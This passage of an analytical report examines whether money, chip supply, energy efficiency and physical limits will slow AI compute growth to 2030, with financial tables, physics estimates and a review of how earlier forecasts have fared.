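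The companies' own incomes could support only much slower growth. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before any investment, grew about 23% a year, while their capex grew about 70%. On these trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of the cash-flow trend moves that date by about a quarter in either direction.

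Some companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow sooner than the trend projected. For Alphabet, the trend pointed to the first quarter of 2027, but its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was already negative in the second quarter of 2026. It was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, though a fine and a large purchase of TPU inventory made that figure worse. Amazon's and Meta's free cash flows were also negative. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

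Once capex uses all of the companies' cash flow, it can grow only as fast as cash flow does, unless they raise outside money. The table shows how different rates of capex growth would affect computing capacity. It starts from the earlier projection that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows from 300 to 800 units in 2026. It also assumes that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, that all AI spending grows at the same rate, and that no chips are retired.

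| Yearly growth in capex | Capex in 2030 | Share of world output | Stock of computing, end of 2030 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% | 31× |
| 50% | $3.7 trillion | 2.5% | 18× |
| 23% | $1.7 trillion | 1.1% | 10× |
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 0.5% | 6× |

Even if spending stopped growing, the stock of computing power would grow sixfold in four years, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. A limit on money would therefore slow the growth in computing long before stopping it.

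### How developers outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from the big cloud companies, so adding their compute budgets to the capex above would count some of the same chips twice. These budgets have grown faster than capex. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about 4-fold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3-fold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

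Developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The estimates below are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares are based on the assumption that, at the end of 2025, companies were operating about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
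|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing capacity, depending on how long new chips take to go into service. The rest ran other companies' language models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and models for images, biology and robots.

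A developer can increase its share without anyone making a new chip. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That gave Anthropic more capacity but did not increase the combined share of the three companies. Taking capacity from other users could be slow and expensive, because long-term contracts cover much of it.

The opportunity also runs out:

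years until developers use everything = ln(1 ÷ present share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year. If the world's capacity triples every year, they would need all of it after 5.6 years. If it grows only 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured to mid-2026, they would need half of it after about two years and all of it after 3.7 years, in the second half of 2029. Their growth would become harder well before they needed all of it, since Google, Meta and others won't give up their own chips.

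After that, developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply of computing. To keep quadrupling that supply every year, the industry would have to roughly triple its annual spending, because a dollar buys only about 30% more computing each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $29 trillion in 2030, about four-fifths of the world investment assumed above. Epoch AI concludes that this pace would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

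### Borrowing against future revenue

Outside money can fill the gap between capex and income for a while. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies in Epoch AI's analysis issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24.

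In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, a much younger company. Anthropic had announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and others borrowed most of the money. For the chips, a separate company borrows from investors, buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and investors can claim the chips if the payments stop.

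Investors wanted protection because Anthropic has only a short record of paying its bills from revenue. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for chips, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest protected part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the guarantee could be worth at most that 2.75-point difference, or $660 million a year, because the protected lenders are also repaid first, which lowers their rate too. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of loans for the buildings.

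Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers. The evidence is good for 2026, and the lenders put $4.5 billion at risk without a guarantee. But the evidence comes from one borrower whose revenue then rose sharply, and the guarantees leave much of the risk with suppliers who profit from the sales. If Anthropic stopped paying, overall demand for AI would probably have fallen too. Broadcom would then owe money while its own sales were falling, and the used chips might not sell for much.

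Suppliers also invest directly in AI companies. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which brought its funds to roughly $250 billion. If its compute spending kept growing 4-fold a year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would spend about $87 billion in the next twelve months and about $350 billion in the following twelve. Its funds would easily cover the first year, but it would need a lot of revenue or new borrowing to cover the second.

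Bank of America estimates that the cloud companies' capital spending will exceed their cash flow by about $163 billion in 2027, which the bond market could probably supply. If capital spending then grew 77% a year and cash flow 23%, the gap would be about $830 billion in 2028 and $2.1 trillion in 2029. Debt can therefore probably fund the present trend through 2027, but not much longer without a large increase in income from AI.

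### How much revenue the spending needs

Alphabet says about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it writes off over six years, and the rest on data centres that last seven to 40 years. If the buildings are written off over 20 years, $100 of capex costs about $12.60 a year. On that basis, the $725 billion for 2026 adds about $91 billion to yearly costs. If capex grew 77% a year, the equipment and buildings bought from 2026 to 2030 would together cost about $1.9 trillion a year.

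The companies would also have to pay for electricity, staff and research, and provide a return for investors. If these cost as much again, the companies would need revenue of almost $4 trillion a year by 2031, though some of it could come from advertising and ordinary cloud services. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Revenue would have to grow about 85% a year from that level to reach the 2031 figure.

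Revenue is now growing much faster than that. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can be far above what a growing company has earned. Anthropic had a run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

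The figures also differ in quality.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in the company's filing |
| Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company's filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of July 2026 | $65 billion | Reuters, citing one unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate in August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press reports, not published accounts |

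Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which supports the $65 billion figure. There is no such check for OpenAI. Adding the two companies' revenues together also mixes two measures, because when customers buy access through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share.

### Will spending slow from 2027?

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of the financial evidence supports this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive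 short-term capacity and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation. You and Bye also suggest that the 2026 surge may come from coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful, as chatbots did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold that year, but only threefold in 2024.

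Slower growth would be dangerous for a company with large commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over about two decades, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. That total equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Its shares fell more than 10% after it reported its third-quarter results, and investors worry that companies are overspending but also that those that spend too little will fall behind, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

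But growth of 47% in a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year, faster than Anthropic's compute spending has been growing. The expensive short-term capacity is also evidence that demand is not saturated, because a company whose customers wanted no more would have little reason to pay extra for more chips, unless it needed them for research. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that even record capital spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. Cloud companies are also earning more from their new capacity. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion.

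A sharp slowdown in 2027 therefore looks unlikely. The companies have signed contracts, told investors to expect higher spending and found lenders. From 2028 the outcome depends mostly on AI revenue, because the gap becomes too large for lenders to cover based on the companies' existing businesses. Growth of 77% a year through 2030 seems improbable, since it would require a new source of income worth trillions of dollars within five years.

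If spending slows, each dollar should buy more, because memory prices are far above costs and have room to fall. Halving the price of HBM would cut spending on AI chip components by almost a third. Part of the fall in spending would then reduce suppliers' profits rather than the number of chips they make.

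## Limits from physics

Even with unlimited money and factories, physics limits how much computation each joule of energy can provide, how fast signals travel between chips, and how closely engineers can pack hardware that gives off heat.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

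minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 leaves it with one known value. This makes the memory more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered, which normally means warmer. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

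An H100 is rated at 700 watts and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is about 120 million times Landauer's bound.

This ratio greatly overstates the room for improvement, partly because one operation erases many bits. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases at least eight. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows for ten erasures per operation, which cuts the H100's ratio to about 12 million.

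*Photons = Tokens* (2026) reaches a much larger gap, a factor of 10¹⁹, because it counts only the 12 or so bits in a finished token and not the arithmetic needed to choose it. For Kimi K2.6, counting 64 billion operations with ten erasures each would raise the minimum energy per token to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules and shrink the gap to a factor of about 200 million.

Reliability also requires energy. If an energy barrier E keeps a transistor in its state, the chance that random heat pushes it over the barrier is roughly e^(−E/kT) at each opportunity. With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, which makes the transistor useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, limiting the chip to about one error every nine days takes a barrier of 60 kT, or 87 times Landauer's bound.

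### How much better conventional chips could get

Nearly all of today's processors use a type of transistor circuit called CMOS. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the best efficiency such chips could reach. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

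Capacitance measures how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage. The table gives the ranges they considered possible for 4-bit operations, with the geometric midpoint of each.

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
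| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, transistors and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. The researchers also drew many random combinations from the ranges, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that estimate, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

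At the 1.34-fold yearly improvement in efficiency that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured:

years until the limit = ln(207) ÷ ln(1.34) ≈ 18

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, that would be around 2040. The uncertainty is large, with Ho and colleagues estimating room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement, which would last 13 to 24 years. The limit also depends on the number format. By the same squared rule, the limit for 8-bit operations is about 415 times the H100's efficiency, because the rule implies a fourfold gain from halving the bits, while a real chip's speed only doubles. Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the estimate since 2023, and Forethought still used the 200-fold figure in 2025.

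On present trends, AI would reach the limits on memory, factories, electricity and money well before 2040. Physical limits would matter sooner only if efficiency gains had to replace growth in the power supply. If AI's electricity use stopped growing while computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would use up the 207-fold improvement in efficiency in less than six years.

Companies may also stop short of the limit because reaching it isn't worth the money. Markov notes that circuits running slowly at very low voltage may use 100 times less energy. But doing the same work would take many more chips, and chips cost far more than the electricity to run them.

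The estimate applies only to digital chips that separate memory from processor, represent data with electric charge and lose the stored energy as heat each time they switch. It excludes optical links, analogue arithmetic and carbon nanotubes. The only wires it counts are the short ones inside the arithmetic unit, so it leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory, which I think is its most important omission for running language models.

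### The energy to move a bit

An 8-bit operation on an H100 takes 0.35 picojoules (1 pJ is 10⁻¹² joules), even if we attribute all of the chip's power to arithmetic. Moving a single bit often takes more energy than that.

| Movement | Energy per bit |
|---|---|
| Between dies in one package (design target) | 0.25–0.5 pJ |
| Across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Off the chip | 1–10 pJ |
| From HBM | 3.4–6.7 pJ |
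| Through an optical transceiver | 6–19 pJ |

The figures for moving a bit across and off a chip come from Ho and colleagues, and the optical figures are the NVIDIA ones given earlier. Published figures for HBM differ. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.44 pJ for HBM3E, the current type. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models HBM4 at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives a range equivalent to 4 to 7 pJ.

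Most of this energy depends on how far the bit travels. To send a bit, a circuit charges a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, which Ho and colleagues found had not improved meaningfully in one to two decades. At HBM3E's 1.1 volts, charging the wire takes about 0.24 pJ per millimetre, close to the 0.2 pJ that *RPU* assumes. In that paper's model, opening a row of memory cells and driving the external interface take only 0.43 of the 3.44 pJ. Carrying the bit across the memory die and down through the stack takes the other 88%.

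We can now see what better arithmetic would save in the earlier example, a model with 8 billion one-byte weights on one H100. For a single user, each token requires:

- Reading the weights: 64 billion bits × 3.44 pJ ≈ 0.22 joules
- Arithmetic: 16 billion operations × 0.35 pJ ≈ 0.006 joules

Improving the arithmetic 207-fold would cut total energy use by less than 3%. With that example's full batch of 68 users, memory uses about five times as much energy as arithmetic, so the same improvement would cut the total by about a sixth. The savings would be much larger for prefill and training.

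Memory is improving much more slowly than arithmetic. According to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, HBM4 at its top speed uses 0 to 6% less energy per bit than HBM3E at its top speed, depending on the voltage. Reading memory at the H100's full 3.35 terabytes per second takes 90 to 180 watts at the energies in the table. At 20 terabytes per second, a plausible speed for Rubin, it would take 550 to 1,100 watts.

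Moving data over shorter distances would take less energy. *RPU* proposes small memory stacks that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit; HBM3E uses 2.4 times as much. The new memory would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte, and each stack would hold only 768 megabytes, so a large model would have to run across many more chips.

The rest of the data centre also limits how much power more efficient chips can save. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the AI chips' share of the site's power at about 40%. If the chips used almost no power and everything else stayed the same, the site would still need about 60% of its present power.

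### The speed of light and the heat of a dense machine

Light travels 16 centimetres in a vacuum during one cycle of an H100's clock. Signals in wires are slower, and Markov notes that they can no longer cross a whole chip in one cycle.

He also describes a limit that David Fisher derived in 1988 for parallel computers of any size. In t steps a signal can travel a distance proportional to t, so in three dimensions only about t³ processors can contribute to the answer. Each does at most t steps, for a total of about t⁴. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/4) steps on any parallel machine, or T^(1/3) if the machine is flat. If T is a trillion, the minimum is roughly 1,000 steps, or 10,000 on a flat machine.

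Today's AI clusters are far from this limit. Under the latency wall described earlier, each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 1.8 kilometres through fibre. If engineers cut that delay to 0.9 microseconds, a signal could only reach a chip 90 metres away and return in that time, so the size of the building would start to matter.

Fitting the same hardware into a smaller building means removing the same heat from less space. One gigawatt of NVL72 racks, at 120 kilowatts and roughly 1.5 cubic metres each, would fit in a cube 23 metres wide if packed without gaps. Cooling them with water that warmed by 10°C would take a flow of 24 tonnes per second. A cube twice as wide would produce eight times as much heat but have only four times as much surface through which to remove it.

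The same problem arises inside a chip. An H100 gives off up to 0.86 watts per square millimetre, if all its power goes through the processor. Stacking a second processor on top would shorten the wires but double the heat leaving through the same surface. Heat also led Intel to cancel a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004, because it would have needed awkward cooling. The H100's clock is less than half as fast.

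*Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives far higher limits from the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity, but says that computers may never reach them. Markov considers such limits too loose to affect practical computers.

### What the brain shows

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of an H100's power, so human-level thinking is physically possible at that power. But nobody knows how many operations the brain performs, so we can't calculate its efficiency per operation. The 20-watt figure therefore doesn't prove that AI hardware could become thousands of times more efficient, though people often cite it as proof.

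*Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* assumes 10¹⁸ operations per second. Forethought puts a human lifetime's learning at 10²⁴ operations, which works out to about 10¹⁵ per second over 30 years.

| Assumed brain speed | Energy per operation | Compared with an H100 (8-bit) | Compared with the CMOS limit (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ operations/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 18,000 times better | 11 times better |
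| 10¹⁵ operations/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 18 times better | 94 times worse |

Under the first assumption, conventional chips would probably never match the brain, while under the second they would catch up in about ten years at the present rate of improvement. Neither assumption shows that a brain operation is as useful as a chip operation.

Comparing outputs avoids this problem, but the result depends on the task. A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces about three tokens per second, and the brain uses about 6 joules per token. By the earlier estimate, a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 produces 400,000 tokens per second on about 120 kilowatts, or 0.3 joules per token. The rack uses less energy per token, but the brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling a body, and its words may be better.

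The brain's advantage is much clearer in learning. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. A 100-day training run at 100 megawatts, about the size of the largest in early 2025, uses 45,000 times as much. However, a developer can copy a trained model to any number of chips, while every person has to learn separately. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if they state what they include. The brain's total here could also include the energy used by the rest of the body, or by the evolution that shaped the brain.

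The brain offers a useful hint for hardware design because it stores what it has learned in the connections that do the computing and doesn't have to read weights from separate memory such as HBM. Its neurons are also slow, firing at most a few hundred times per second. A chip that copied both features might save energy but still be too slow for many uses.

### Alternatives to conventional chips

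**In-memory computing** does arithmetic inside or beside the memory, which directly reduces the largest use of energy, moving data. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives the energy for an operation as 3,010 pJ on a conventional server and 170 pJ in memory. *Sangam* (2025) estimates that its design for running language models would use about a tenth of the energy of a GPU in nearly all the cases it tested. Even in this design, opening and reading the memory cells takes 80 to 95% of the energy, so further gains would have to come from better memory. These figures are estimates for a design, which are weaker evidence than measurements on a working product.

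**Neuromorphic chips** imitate neurons that stay silent until something changes. In *AI is hitting a wall*, Roy suggests using them in drones with cameras that record only changes in the image. He gives no measured savings, and the case for language models is less obvious because every new token requires a full pass through the network.

Optical hardware already works well in links, but optical arithmetic is much less mature. An optical system that stores its weights electronically would still have to read and convert them.

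**Reversible computing** avoids Landauer's bound by not erasing information. The circuit keeps enough information to run backwards and recovers most of the energy it used to charge its wires. Markov describes superconducting circuits at 4 K that used less energy than the bound, but they apparently could not scale to large sizes. Cooling alone does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The bound is 75 times lower at 4 K than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which exactly cancels the gain.

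**Thermodynamic computers** let a physical system settle into an answer, using random thermal motion rather than suppressing it. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) shows that Landauer's bound applies to stable memory rather than to computing. In the paper's model, inference could in principle need no energy if it ran infinitely slowly. At the fastest usable speed, it would need about kT for each number in the widest layer, however many weights the network had. Storing the weights would still require a minimum amount of energy.

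Existing machines are tiny by comparison. Tkachenko cites an analogue processor with eight cells that can invert matrices. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a thermodynamic computer, if built, would cut the energy needed to recognise handwritten digits by a factor of more than 10 million. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that any computation finished in a limited time must use more energy than Landauer's minimum, and that practical energy use is usually many orders of magnitude higher.

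Unconventional processors also use power to exchange data. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a computer whose bits flip at random with adjustable odds. It estimates that in a projected version with about 50,000 bits on six chips, the logic would use 1.5 watts and the links 2 to 4 watts.

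## Forecasts of growth to 2030 and their record so far

A training run needs power, chips and data at the same time, so the scarcest of them sets its size. Epoch AI compared these limits in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a forecast published in August 2024. The largest runs had then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about 4-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would give:

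5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is 10,000 times what OpenAI's GPT-4 probably used, about as large an increase as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers then estimated the largest training run each limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 | Supply for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1–5 GW |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 2–45 GW |
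| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 20–400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP | |

### How Epoch AI reached 2 × 10²⁹

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit training to double efficiency again and runs to last three times as long:

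power needed = 27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

To estimate the power supply, the researchers assumed that American data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW, a little more than it needed. The estimate was deliberately cautious because it assumed that power plants would not be built faster than utilities and analysts then expected.

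Epoch AI thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip production. It expected the number of chips produced to grow 30 to 100% a year, and each year's new chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so if one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Epoch AI's central projection was that 100 million would be available for a single run, far more than the 20 million needed.

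Data was the most uncertain limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, the run would use about 820 trillion tokens, while the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion. Epoch AI thought images, video and audio could triple the supply. It left out synthetic data (text that AI models write for training). However, it estimated that making such data might only double the compute needed for a run.

Epoch AI found that power was the tightest limit, followed by chips. The trend leads to 2 × 10²⁹, which is also the middle, on a logarithmic scale, of the range for power across several sites. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, but with little room to spare. It did not try to determine whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars such a cluster would cost.

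### The trends in *AI in 2030*

A year later Google DeepMind commissioned a second forecast, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which extends each recent trend unless the researchers see a clear reason for it to break. In this forecast, training compute keeps growing 4- to 5-fold a year, so the largest models of 2030 use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. AI companies' revenue triples every year. The installed capacity of AI chips grows 2.3-fold a year, the power for frontier AI 2.1-fold and AI's total electricity use 1.6-fold. *AI in 2030* gives AI's share of the world's electricity in 2030 as 1.2% in one place and over 2% in another.

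Some of these trends cannot continue together for long. The researchers note that a frontier training run occupies only about 2.5% of the world's AI capacity, so runs have room to grow faster than the total. At 4.5-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes 4.6 years. Installed capacity would grow 46-fold in that time:

share of world capacity = 2.5% × 1,000 ÷ 46 ≈ 54%

No developer is likely to get half of the world's chips for one run. A run would need a smaller share if it lasted longer or if installed capacity grew faster. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the share would be about 31%, a little above the 26% that Epoch AI considered realistic in 2024.

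Epoch AI names three kinds of change that could break the trends. First, investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly. Second, chips or energy could run short. Third, AI could automate much of its own research and development, which would probably speed up growth.

### The case for an earlier slowdown

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, that money will run out before anything else. He compares the systems used for the largest training runs.

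| Year | System | Cost | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2028 (extrapolated) | | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The systems' speed grew 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Performance per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from spending more. Nesov considers $140 billion in 2028 "borderline plausible", but the same trend leads to $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone would pay that unless AI had by then become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar:

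years for another 2,000-fold increase = ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 23

The increase that took six years from 2022 to 2028 would then last until about 2050.

A commenter on the post considers this too pessimistic, because chip designers' profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing. The commenter expects chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and the chips to improve 1.2-fold a year, which together give about 1.56-fold annual growth. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov replies that the avoidable margins are at most about 60% of a system's cost, so even removing them would save less than three years, and only once.

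Nesov also expects data to run short sooner than Epoch AI does. He cites research showing that a mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each weight it uses, perhaps 240 tokens instead of the Chinchilla rule's 20. At that ratio, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 2,800 trillion tokens. That is within Epoch AI's range, but more than five times its central estimate for text on the web. However, Nesov also cites evidence that repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text.

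Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that investors reach a fixed limit. Investors are uncertain about returns, so they prefer to increase spending in steps of perhaps 10-fold and see how each pays off, but larger projects take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
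| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay the cluster to around 2035.

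The size of the delay is uncertain. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the first tenfold step takes one year longer and the next two years longer, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2033. The article also gives the extra lead time as eight months in one passage. Training compute could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two, according to the article, because developers could use more of their chips for training.

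A forum commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts a later slowdown, with fairly quick growth until 2029–2031. By then, a training system would draw 5 GW and cost its developer at least $50 billion a year.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

| Measure | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, July 2025 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Largest known training run, mid-2026 | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
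| Growth in computing capacity added each year | 1.9- to 2.9-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Growth in total computing capacity | 2.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
| TSMC's advanced packaging, end of 2025 | 54,000 wafers a month | 70,000 wafers a month |
| Power of the largest site | 1–5 GW by 2030 | about 1.2 GW in November 2026 |
| Growth in OpenAI's compute spending | 2.2-fold a year, then slower | 3-fold planned for 2026 |

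The total-capacity forecast comes from *AI in 2030*, and the spending forecast comes from the article on lead times. The other forecasts follow from the 2024 assumptions.

**Training runs.** The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. At release, its training compute was nearly three times the 2024 trend. If reinforcement learning used about half of that compute, as xAI's chart suggested, pre-training alone was much closer to the trend. By mid-2026 the trend had risen above Grok 4's total compute.

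This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies rarely publish the compute they use. The trend implied a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, roughly a third of what Colossus 2 could do in three months, so hardware was not the obstacle. Developers can also choose smaller runs, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

Developers can delay training runs for reasons unrelated to supply. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August while it strengthened its safety controls. If the largest training run of 2026 were smaller than forecast, that would not by itself show that chips or power had run short.

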